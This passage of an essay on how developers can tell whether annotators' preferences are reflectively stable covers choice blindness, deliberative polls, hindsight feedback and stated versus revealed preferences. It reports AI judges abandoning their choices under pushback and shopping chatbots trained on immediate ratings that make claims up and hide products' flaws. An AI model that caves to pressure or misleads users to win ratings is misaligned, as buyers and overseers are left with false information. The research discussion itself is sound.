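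Tesser's explanation in *Self-Generated Attitude Change* (1978) is that thinking brings a person's beliefs into line with her overall feeling. She comes up with thoughts that fit the feeling and reinterprets or dismisses those that don't. An annotator who likes the flattering reply might decide that its vagueness leaves room for creativity.

If a few minutes of such thinking raises her utility difference from 1 to 1.5, then under the Bradley-Terry formula the chance that she gives the same answer on two later occasions rises from 61% to 70%. She now looks more stable, although she has learned nothing and considered no objection. A developer who tells everyone to think carefully and then keeps only the answers that people repeat may have created some of the stability being selected for.

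Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, say studies have repeatedly shown that more opportunity to think makes attitudes more extreme. The size and cause of this effect are less certain. Tesser's theory predicts that people who think about others in more complex ways will respond differently to extra thinking, but *Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change* reports results that contradict this prediction and suggest limits on how general and powerful the effect is.

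Clarkson, Valente and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information*, found that people who feared being wrong dwelt more on thoughts that went against their own attitude. An annotator may therefore search for her own mistakes when choosing between two doses of a child's medicine, but she has little reason to when choosing between two jokes. Asking "what would make the other reply better?" might bring some of the same caution to low-stakes comparisons, although it pushes annotators in one direction, as Baron and Leshner's request did.

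Careful thought can also fail to remove irrelevant influences. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had professional philosophers judge moral puzzles, such as whether someone may sacrifice one person to save several (the trolley problem). The order and wording of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as those of other academics. Making them pause and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case didn't reduce either effect. Philosophers who reported having had a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected.

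One of these philosophers could have kept her answer after the pause and still have answered differently if the cases had come in another order. A developer can test for this effect by showing groups of annotators the cases in different orders and comparing the groups' answers before and after asking them to think. If the groups differ as much after thinking as they did before, thinking has not removed the effect of order.

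### What giving reasons changes

Explaining a choice can have the opposite effect from thinking about it. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (Min, 2005) reports that just thinking made people's attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing their reasons made them slightly less extreme. A developer who mixed the two requests could find no overall change even if both had shifted people's preferences.

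Less extreme attitudes aren't necessarily better. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues let participants choose a poster to take home, but had some of them first think about why they liked or disliked the posters. Those participants tended to choose a different type of poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it than the others were with theirs. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons rely on features that are easy to describe, then regret the choice when their original feelings return.

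The later rating gives some independent evidence about which choice served people better, which makes this experiment unusually relevant. By that measure, giving reasons led to worse choices. But people mainly want to enjoy a poster, and they don't need a good argument for enjoying it. Checking a dose against a child's weight also means giving a reason, and is clearly better than choosing the reply with the nicer tone. An annotator who must justify every choice between chatbot replies may give too much weight to bullet points and length, which are easy to mention, and too little to warmth.

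What a person has to explain also matters. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people's political positions became less extreme after they explained step by step how a policy would work, but not after they gave reasons for supporting or opposing it. In later replications with more people, explaining the policy still made people feel that they understood it less well, but it didn't make their positions less extreme. People can therefore keep a preference even after discovering a gap in the knowledge it was based on.

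### Defending a choice they never made

The most troubling evidence about explanations comes from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other one and asked why they had chosen it. People caught only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. In later studies of moral and political attitudes, people caught between a third and half of the swaps.

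*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with 50 online annotators and chatbot replies from HH-RLHF. Each annotator compared 20 pairs of replies. After four of the choices, the next page showed the rejected reply under a heading that described it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Annotators pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%).

One annotator picked a reply that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page swapped in a reply stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the annotator praised it for being specific and accurate. Justifications for swapped replies did not differ in length or timing from justifications for real choices, so a developer couldn't have used either measure to tell them apart.

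The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. A swap counted as detected only if the annotator explicitly objected to it, and criticising the reply on the screen wasn't enough. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications matched the reply the person had actually chosen. Annotators also saw only one reply while writing, so poor memory for unfamiliar text could explain much of the result. AI models did most of the coding, although people checked the classifications of what each justification was about.

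Wu concludes that developers may be training on preferences that annotators construct as they go, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Each annotator chose with both replies in view, and the swap came afterwards, so the choice itself could still have been stable. In a further test, Wu reversed labels at random. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected replies halved at about 16% wrong labels for a small reward model and about 33% for a larger one. This shows how wrong labels affect training, but the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because developers don't normally swap people's choices.

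The swaps do undermine the use of written justifications, such as those in HelpSteer3, as a marker of reflectively stable preferences. If people can write an equally good defence of the reply they rejected, a fluent defence is very weak evidence that they would stand by their choice.

Writing a defence of a preference may also change the preference. Wu cites experiments in which people later favoured faces they only believed they had chosen, and in which swapping people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. To test for such an effect, a developer could ask a random half of annotators for reasons, then ask everyone the same question again a month later. If those who gave reasons give the same answer more often, explaining their preferences may have made them firmer without improving them.

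### Asking an AI judge to reconsider

Some developers replace annotators with AI judges, and Wu tested 15 such judges. In one condition, the experimenter calmly told the model that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models could usually look back at the reasoning in their first answer. When that answer contained only a choice, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, and one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

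Another condition was closer to a reflection prompt. The experimenter correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and suggested reconsidering. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Models that corrected a false claim about their choice mostly abandoned that choice when someone disagreed with it. A developer who used this wording to look for stable judgements would mainly measure how easily each model gives in. The 15 models included several small or older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, so newer judges may behave differently.

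### A chatbot that interviews people first

Some researchers have tried to build reflection into the collection of preferences. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, or IRDA, in which a language model questions a person about a value before predicting her judgements. In the main study, the value was respect, and people judged how a blue character behaved while gathering apples in an area that it shared with three others. The system works like this:

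1. It groups examples of the character's behaviour by similarity and shows the person a typical one from each group. She comments on whether each is respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also suggests features she could consider instead.
3. She responds to the guesses and suggestions. If her view of respect has changed, she can go through the examples again.
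4. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks her to judge and explain that one.
5. The language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new examples on her behalf.

In step 4, the system measures uncertainty as 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the model assigns to "respectful" and "disrespectful". The uncertainty is 0.9 if these are 0.55 and 0.45, but 0.1 if they are 0.95 and 0.05, so asking is less useful in the second case.

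Twenty-one people took part in the study of respect, and nine in another about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The conversations lasted 16 to 18 minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers compared IRDA's predictions with those of a version that had no reflective conversation. The last column shows the results for a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels.

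| | IRDA | Without the reflective conversation | Network trained on 30 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Self-driving car | 65% | 53% | 79% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. IRDA needed only four examples per person in the respect study and six in the car study, which makes it attractive when labels are scarce. But the 12-point gain in the car study is uncertain (95% range 4 to 27), and the network did much better there once it had enough labels.

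### Does better prediction mean better reflection?

Blair and colleagues take these gains as evidence that structured reflection helps. Reflection may have helped, but the conversation also gave the language model more information. If a participant explains that she cares only about whether the character leaves its orchard, the model can predict her better even if she has thought that for years. Blair and colleagues report that IRDA did better even with people whose opinions were fixed, which suggests that some of the gain came from people communicating their views rather than changing them.

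Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so another possible explanation is that the conversation changed the answers the model had to predict. Suppose a participant would have judged 20 scenarios by a mixture of rules of thumb, and the model could have predicted 12 of her judgements. During the conversation, the model suggests that respect means staying in one's own orchard. She adopts this rule, and the model now predicts 19. Accuracy rises from 60% to 95% whether the suggestion clarified what she already cared about or replaced it.

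To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have needed to ask people to label some scenarios before the conversation, ask a control group to label them without a conversation, and ask again later. The evidence so far shows that a conversation can help a system predict the answers people give a few minutes afterwards.

### An interviewer that steers

The interviews with participants show that steering is a real possibility. Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions led at least five of the 21 people in the study of respect to revise their definition, while at least one kept their original view. They treat this as a benefit of reflective dialogue, and often it may be, because a good adviser reminds people of considerations they had overlooked. But a person might also accept a suggestion because it sounds expert, or because it gives them an easy rule for the 50 labels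 ahead.

A developer can measure the influence of an interviewer's suggestions by varying them at random. In an invented example, the interviewer asks 100 people whether respect includes clearing up rubbish, and another 100 whether it includes staying in one's own orchard. Later, 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second use the rule about rubbish, so the interviewer's choice of topic has changed the rule that about 30 people in 100 use.

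Those 30 may never have thought about rubbish. If so, giving everyone both suggestions should remove most of the difference, whichever comes first. If people still favour whichever they heard first, the order of the interview partly determines their definition of respect, much as the order of reading determined the values of Carlsmith's altruist. The developer could also include a suggestion that nobody has reason to accept, such as judging respect by which side of the screen the apples are on. Anyone who adopts it is probably deferring, as with the reversed rules in the lottery experiments.

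Steering could become worse if developers trained the interviewer to improve its predictions. People who follow one simple rule are easier to predict than people who weigh seven considerations, so training would favour questions that simplify people's views. The simplified views would also look more stable on a retest, since participants in the kidney studies who relied on fewer features contradicted themselves less. A developer who watched only accuracy and consistency would see both improve, even if the interviewer had led people to drop considerations they might have kept after reflecting well.

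## Reversal under new information

Asking people to wait, think or give reasons usually doesn't give them new facts. A developer could instead tell Lonnie, the traveller who craves milk, that he is dehydrated, and he would probably choose something else. His reversal would show that the craving for milk wasn't reflectively stable, but not that he had changed his mind about anything he cares about.

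### Aims and means

Lonnie wants milk at least partly because he thinks it will make him feel better, which philosophers call an instrumental desire. The tea drinker has an intrinsic desire, since she wants tea for itself because she likes the taste. Learning a new fact about effects can remove an instrumental desire without changing the aim behind it.

Suppose an annotator compares two replies about a child's medicine. Reply A states a dose confidently, while reply B gives a different dose and hedges. She cares a lot about the dose being right, and she also slightly likes a confident tone. Her utility difference in favour of A might then be:

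$$\Delta = 6 \times (\text{chance A is right} - \text{chance B is right}) + 1$$

A rater compares two answers about a drug dose, A and B. She gives accuracy a weight of 6, and her liking for A's tone adds 1 in A's favor. She takes confidence as a sign of accuracy, so she gives A a 75% chance of being right and B a 25% chance. Her preference for A over B, Δ, is 6 × (0.75 − 0.25) + 1 = 4, and by the Bradley-Terry formula she picks A 98% of the time. Then a pharmacist tells her that B has the right dose. Δ falls to 6 × (0 − 1) + 1 = −5, and she picks A less than 1% of the time.

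The reflection shift of −9 is large, but it came from a change in her belief about which reply was accurate. Her weights of 6 on accuracy and 1 on confidence stayed the same. A developer who discarded her records as unstable would lose good evidence that she wants accurate doses. She also still prefers confidence, because if both replies gave the right dose, Δ would be 1 and she would pick the confident one 73% of the time.

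Another annotator might start with the same Δ of 4 because he loves a confident tone and doesn't care whether the dose is right. The pharmacist's correction wouldn't change his preference. The two annotators could have the same first choices, margin labels and response times, so measuring intensity better wouldn't help predict which of them would switch.

People usually want a thing partly for itself and partly as a means to something else, and new information can change both. Full-information theories allow that someone who gets to know a thing thoroughly may come to want it for itself, or stop wanting it. But when a reversal follows a plain correction like the pharmacist's, the original preference more likely rested on a false belief about how to get what the person wanted.

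### Switching and staying put

Annotators may keep their choice after hearing new information because they already knew it or because they don't believe it. A nurse who knew the correct dose and picked B from the start stays with B, since the pharmacist tells her nothing new. A man who picked A stays with A because he never believes pharmacists. If a developer decided to trust people who change their minds when they learn something, because the first annotator was right to switch, this would penalise the nurse.

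Switching is just as ambiguous, because someone who abandons A when she hears about the dose may also abandon it when she hears that a footballer likes B.

A better sign is selective responsiveness, which means that a person's preference changes in response to relevant true information but not to irrelevant or merely vivid information. Testing for it requires at least two kinds of message. In this invented example, everyone starts with a Δ of 2 in favour of A, and any message that affects a person shifts her Δ by −4. The relevant message is that A's dose is wrong, and the irrelevant one is a moving story about a sick child whose parents happened to prefer B.

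| Pattern | Picks A at the start | Picks A after the relevant fact | Picks A after the irrelevant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectively responsive | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Suggestible | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Unmoved | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Moved only by the story | 88% | 88% | 12% |

A test that used only the relevant fact wouldn't distinguish the selectively responsive person from the suggestible one. Subtracting the effect of an irrelevant fact from the effect of the relevant one wouldn't be enough either, because the suggestible person and the unmoved one would both score zero.

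When the message doesn't change a person's preference, the developer needs to ask follow-up questions, such as which dose she believed was right before the message and which she believes is right now. If she already knew the right dose, she had no reason to change her choice. If she didn't believe the message, the problem may be the source. If she accepts that A's dose is wrong and still picks A, either she is being dogmatic or she wanted something other than accuracy from the reply. The developer can also ask which reply she would choose if the dose in her preferred one turned out to be wrong. The nurse would say that she would switch. A dogmatist might say the same, but he would then have named a condition that the developer could test later.

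A strong preference is harder to shift, so intensity alone can make someone look unmoved, and a weak preference can make her look suggestible. Intensity alone is less likely to make her respond to a relevant fact but not to an irrelevant message, because her preference is equally strong whichever she hears. This gives the comparison an advantage over the other markers, but only if the irrelevant message is a fair match. If it is dull and the relevant fact is alarming, people may respond to the alarm. The developer should choose an irrelevant message that grabs attention at least as well as the relevant fact, and check that it changes some people's preferences.

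No study described below ran the whole test. Most gave people relevant information, or something close to it, without a matched irrelevant message.

### Finding out that you can't explain

Sometimes the new information people get is that they know less than they thought. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies, such as a national flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants then explained, step by step, how two of the policies would work, and rated their understanding again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

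Their positions also became slightly more moderate. The researchers scored extremity from 0 to 3 by distance from the middle of the scale. The average fell from 1.41 to 1.28 among people who gave their position both before and after explaining. Those people might have felt that they ought to back down after a poor explanation, so another group stated a position only afterwards. That group's average was 1.19.

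In a second experiment, 47 people explained how policies worked and 65 listed reasons for their positions. Explaining moderated people's positions, but listing reasons didn't. In a third experiment, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or donate to a campaign group. Among those who started with the most extreme positions, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

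This would be useful to developers if it held up, because a preference that weakens when someone finds a gap in her understanding probably depended on that understanding. But the original evidence was weak. The paper reports that the difference between explaining and listing reasons in the second experiment was significant at the 5% level, yet its test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.051.

In preregistered studies, Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and ran new versions of the third with 343. As before, explaining a policy lowered people's sense of how well they understood it, but it didn't make their positions less extreme, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. People who justified their views came to hold them more strongly,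 which the original experiment hadn't found overall. FORRT, which keeps an online record of replications, also lists a failed attempt from 2023 by Walker and colleagues.

The replications should count for more, because they were larger and the researchers couldn't choose their analysis after seeing the data. There may still be an effect on some issues. One later study found that explaining how a policy works moderated people's views when they judged the policy by its consequences, but not when the issue involved a protected value. We would expect this from the distinction between aims and means. If someone opposes a policy because she thinks it is wrong in itself, not knowing how it works gives her little reason to reconsider.

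Even a successful replication would be evidence of moderation, not reversal. A person who moves from "strongly in favour" to "in favour" would still choose the same side in a comparison.

### A weekend of information

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, a much more thorough way of informing people. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend together. Participants get briefing material that people from different sides have checked, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. They don't have to reach a consensus, and at the end they answer the original questions again in private.

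Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell described the first national deliberative poll in *Considered Opinions* (2002). About 300 people from across Britain met in Manchester for a weekend in 1994 to discuss crime. Beforehand, 57% thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime, and afterwards 38% did. Participants presumably wanted less crime throughout, so they seem to have changed their minds about how to reduce it.

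But participants may have changed their views over the weekend for reasons other than the information, such as a persuasive neighbour or a sense of what the organisers wanted. A control group can rule out some other causes, such as news during the same period. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues used one in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), a study of a meeting of more than 500 American voters. The participants' views on policy converged more than those of the control group, who only answered the questions. Because the control group had neither the information nor the contact with other people at the meeting, the comparison can't show which of the two changed participants' minds.

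To separate the effect of new information from that of social pressure, researchers could send some people only the briefing material and have others meet to discuss something else. Developers could do this fairly cheaply with annotators. If a fact sheet about medicines changed annotators' choices between doses as much as a discussion did, developers would have less reason to attribute the change to social pressure.

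### Estimating informed opinion without informing anyone

Giving facts to every annotator is expensive. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used statistics to estimate what the American public would think if everyone were well informed, with data from the national election surveys of 1988 and 1992. The method works like this:

1. Score each person's political knowledge from factual questions in the survey.
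2. Fit a model that predicts opinions from knowledge, from characteristics such as income, and from combinations of the two, so that knowledge can go with different opinions in different groups.
3. Give everyone the highest knowledge score and leave their other characteristics alone.
4. Average the opinions that the model now predicts.

Here is an invented example with a proposed rent subsidy and a population of half renters and half homeowners:

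| | Well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest | Actual support | Estimated informed support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 10% | 70% | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| Homeowners | 50% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 30% | | | 46% | 50% |

The overall figure rises by only four points because the groups move in opposite directions. The ordinary survey understated renters' support most, since few of them knew enough to see what the subsidy would do for them. Althaus found that low and uneven knowledge often makes real surveys misrepresent the mix of views in a society.

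The estimate assumes that if a poorly informed renter learned more, she would think like the informed renters. But people who follow politics closely may differ from her in ways the survey didn't measure, such as having politically active friends, and those differences could explain their opinions. General knowledge is also a rough guide to whether someone knows the fact that matters, since a person can name all the senators and still think that foreign aid takes up a quarter of the budget. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used randomised experiments as well as ordinary surveys, and found that specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the US budget went on foreign aid, influenced people's judgements in ways that measures of general knowledge didn't adequately capture.

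A dispute over the US tax cut of 2001 shows why it matters to allow for people's different aims when measuring how information affects their preferences. In *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (2005), Larry Bartels found that better-informed people were much more likely to view the cut negatively, and attributed the public's support for it entirely to ignorance. Other political scientists reanalysed the same data and found that among Republicans and conservatives, the better informed were more likely to support it. If so, information helped people match their choice to what they already wanted, rather than moving everyone's preferences in the same direction.

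The same could happen with chatbot replies. A developer might use experts' choices to estimate what ordinary annotators would choose if they knew more. This seems reasonable for questions about the dose of a medicine, where nearly everyone has the same aim. It is riskier for questions about whether to accept a painful treatment that might add a few months of life, because doctors' choices would reflect their own view of that trade-off as well as their knowledge. In both cases the method estimates choices for groups, so it can't identify which individual records would flip.

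### Beliefs about what an AI system can do

This problem also arises in preference learning, because people's choices depend partly on what they believe about the system they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one.

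Suppose the cliff road is worth +10 if the car arrives and −10 if it falls, and the safe road is worth 0. An annotator who believes the car has a 90% chance of arriving expects 9 − 1 = 8 from the cliff road and prefers it. If she learns that the real chance is 40%, she expects 4 − 6 = −2 and prefers the safe road. In both cases, she wants the car to arrive quickly and in one piece.

The researchers tested whether beliefs like this affect real choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. All the drives were legal. After excluding people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each.

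People who had seen the crash wrote less favourably about the car's abilities and chose the cautious drives more. The difference from people who had seen good driving was significant (p = 0.015) but modest. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about 66% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% if the videos had made no difference. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

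This supports the claim that changing a belief can change a recorded preference. It doesn't show that any one person's preference reversed, because each person answered under only one condition. The analysis also included only answers given with extreme confidence, so it would have excluded answers from people whom a video left unsure, though such people may be the most affected by information.

It is also hard to tell whether people responded to the information or to its vividness. The car's ability is relevant, since the instructions said the choices would help improve it. But one crash is little evidence of that ability, and crashes are memorable. An equally frightening but irrelevant video, such as one of a crash involving a human driver, would have helped separate the two explanations.

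Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on. Their simulations partly support this. They varied how often a simulated agent made random moves and how often the labeller thought it did. The labeller with the correct belief got the best results at three of the four rates tested. But when 10% of moves were random, a labeller who wrongly assumed that none were got an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for the labeller with the correct belief.

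Earlier work has tried to infer people's goals and their mistaken beliefs together. These methods need more than a record of choices, because a person who picks a cliff road could be confident that the car will get through safely or happy to take risks. Asking her how likely she thinks the car is to get through would help separate the two.

### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to let people see what happened before they give feedback. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings of one chatbot fell sharply when buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, while ratings of a chatbot trained with hindsight stayed level. The training method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, goes through these steps:

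1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about some products and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. An evaluator compares two such episodes, knowing how each one ended.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on the evaluator's choices.

In the main experiments, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback, so this training used no human preferences. Real people tested the finished chatbots, and a separate study compared people's feedback with the language model's.

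Collecting feedback after the outcome works because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. If customers give feedback straight after the conversation, the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic, but a false promise about the resolution doesn't help once they have seen the outcome. Even a simulator that makes mistakes gives the chatbot no reason to lie, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's claims.

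Liang and colleagues also measured how well people's purchases served them. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. People advised by the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing. Those advised by the hindsight-trained chatbot averaged 0.43. The immediate ratings people gave the hindsight-trained chatbot were also related to their scores, while ratings of the other chatbot showed no detectable relationship.

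Asking for a rating in hindsight is close to asking Railton's question of what an informed adviser would want for someone in the person's original position. The buyer now knows about the resolution, but she is judging the advice she got before she knew. Because the researchers assigned her a single requirement, it is also clear what information is relevant. Real shoppers seldom have just one requirement, and they may find out what they want only after using the television for a while.

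Outcomes can also mislead raters. A chatbot might recommend the most reliable bicycle in the shop, and the buyer might get the one in a hundred that breaks. Her angry rating would be based on a real and vivid event that is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Simulating many outcomes for the same advice would average out the luck that affects a single real purchase.

What people learn in hindsight also depends on what they chose. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so their feedback would not correct a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good product. A chatbot trained on such feedback from real customers might learn to discourage purchases.

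### Choosing the facts

Whoever chooses which facts people see can determine which option they prefer, even if every fact is true and relevant. Suppose an annotator has a Δ of 2 in favour of a business plan, and there are five facts for it and five against, each of which should shift her Δ by 0.5. If she hears all ten, the shifts cancel and she still picks the plan 88% of the time. If she hears only the five against, Δ falls to −0.5 and she picks it 38% of the time. She has responded properly to each fact and would pass a test of selective responsiveness, but the result mostly reflects which facts she was shown.

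Shopping chatbots trained on immediate feedback made things up, and they also tended to play up a product's good points and leave out its bad ones. If a developer used the same kind of chatbot to brief annotators, the annotators' informed preferences could be the ones the chatbot was trained to produce.

For preference data, it is safer to judge which facts are relevant by the annotator's own aims, since those are what the developer is trying to learn. An older view would let an expert decide. According to *The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus, 2010), Marx and Edmund Burke held that people's political interests are objective, so an observer can identify them without asking. But an expert might dismiss how farmers treat their hens as irrelevant to a choice of recipe, when the annotator cares about it more than the taste.

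The developer can do this by asking her which facts would matter before she knows which reply they favour. She might tick "whether the dose is correct" and leave "whether the author is famous" blank. The developer then reveals both facts and checks whether her preference changes as her list implies. This prevents her from dismissing an unwelcome fact afterwards and the developer from deciding alone which facts matter. The list will miss considerations she hasn't thought of unless others contribute, so it should include some suggested by people who disagree with each other, as the briefing material for deliberative polls does.

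The developer can also give different annotators different random halves of the available facts. If the groups' preferences differ widely but converge once everyone has seen all the facts, the difference came from which facts each group saw first. If the preferences stay far apart, the order in which people learn the facts matters, and there may be no single answer that full information would lead them to.

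Vividness is the hardest part to judge because it can inform people as well as distract them. Brandt and Lewis both wanted people to picture their options fully. A smoker who can recite the risks of lung disease may not fully grasp them until she visits a ward. A film of the ward could correct her picture of the disease, or it could frighten her into overestimating the risk. A developer can check by asking her, before and after the film, to estimate the risk and describe what the illness is like. If both answers become more accurate, the film informed her. If her preference changes while her answers stay the same or get worse, the film was probably only vivid.

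## Agreement between what people say and what they choose

The last of the four markers is agreement between what someone says she wants, her stated preference, and what her choices suggest she wants, her revealed preference. A developer can check for it without giving her new facts or asking her to reconsider. If a user tells a survey that she wants blunt advice and then keeps choosing blunt replies, the agreement may suggest that she would stand by that choice, though it doesn't establish it.

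An annotator's preference label falls somewhere between a stated preference and a real choice. She picks a reply but won't have to follow its advice, so her pick is much like a survey answer. A user who acts on the advice, or returns to the same chatbot the next week, reveals more about their preferences.

### Why words and choices come apart

| What separates them | Example | Which is probably closer to the idealised preference |
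|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical stakes | A woman says she would pay $40 for a health course, then remembers the rent and declines | Her refusal |
| Temptation | A user says he wants less outrage in his feed, and clicks on it every evening | His words |
| Habit | A man says he prefers the new map app, and opens the old one without thinking | His words |
| A wish to look good | A woman tells an interviewer that she wants documentaries, and happily watches comedies | Her viewing |
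| Different options | A reader says she likes long articles, but picks short ones on a site whose long ones are bad | Both, since they don't conflict |

The last column contains guesses, and more detail could reverse any of them. The man who clicks on outrage might be following a local scandal he cares about, and might ask for less of it only because his friends think following the news closely is unhealthy.

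People's words can also be worse than their acts on serious matters. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned from the adults around him that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing, and he believes he ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he lies to protect Jim because he cares about his friend. A developer who always trusted words over acts would wrongly learn from Huck that Jim should be turned in.

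A gap therefore shows that something differs between the two situations, but not whether to trust what people say or what they choose. The developer can sometimes find the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the documentary lover's answers shift towards comedies when she answers in private, she was probably trying to look good. If the man who clicks on outrage picks calmer stories when he chooses them a day ahead, temptation is a better explanation for his clicks.

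### Who does what they said they would

People often say they would buy something at a given price and then don't buy it. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and one remedy is to ask everyone who says yes how sure they are. Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2008), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, compare two ways to answer that question: a choice between "probably sure" and "definitely sure", and a ten-point scale. They report that both have removed the bias when researchers count only sufficiently certain answers as a yes.

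The remedy probably works because people's certainty about a purchase depends on how far the price is from what they think the product is worth. A woman who thinks the health course is worth $150 to her can be sure she would pay $40, while one who thinks it is worth $45 can't. In an invented example, 100 people say yes to the course. Forty are definitely sure, with a utility difference Δ of 4 in favour of buying, and sixty are probably sure, with a Δ of 0.5. Having to pay real money lowers everyone's Δ by 2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% of the first group and 18% of the second then buy the course, about 46 people in all. Counting only the definitely sure answers predicts 40 buyers, which is much closer than the 100 predicted by counting every yes.

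The forecast is good, but it identifies people with strong preferences rather than reflectively stable ones. Real money affected both groups equally, so the people whose words matched their acts differed from the others only in intensity. The forecast is also more accurate for the total than for individuals, since about five of the 40 people who were sure don't buy and 11 of the others do.

Certainty calibration also treats the purchase as the correct answer. That makes sense for forecasting how many courses will sell. But if a smoker is definitely sure that he will buy cigarettes tomorrow, and does, his correct prediction doesn't show that he would still want to buy them on reflection.

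### Outrage in a feed

Social media companies mostly choose what to show by predicting engagement, such as whether a user will reply to a post, share it or linger on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people say they want what such a system picks. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

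Overall, users rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political picks, which were angrier, 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the algorithm would be rated above a random recent one about 45% of the time. The difference in anger was much larger, and by the same calculation the algorithm's tweet would be the angrier of the two about 70% of the time.

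Milli and colleagues point to earlier experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their tweets. They conclude that the algorithm serves revealed preferences better than stated ones, particularly for politics. But they didn't compare each person's clicks with her answers, so the study can't show how often the two agree, or how the people for whom they agree differ from everyone else. An angry reply also counts as engagement, even if the person writing it wishes she had never seen the tweet.

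The researchers then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted, out of about twenty. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's timeline, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

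This result would be strange if people's stated preferences were simply their reflective ones, since a person thinking carefully about politics would presumably want to hear some opposing arguments and would dislike unfair attacks on either side. Polite tweets from opponents may have been rare among the twenty, leaving users few to choose. Users were also giving quick answers of "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to one tweet after another, which is deliberate but hardly good reflection. A developer who replaced clicks with such answers would probably reduce outrage, but might also give people more of what they already believe.

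### People who choose the same way under every framing

Economists have a method that avoids having to decide which of two conflicting choices is right. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start with the people whose choice doesn't depend on how someone presents the options, and then ask whether those people resemble everyone else. The method works even if each person chooses only once, given four assumptions:

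1. The framing doesn't change what people want.
2. Chance, or something equally unrelated to their choices, determines which framing people see.
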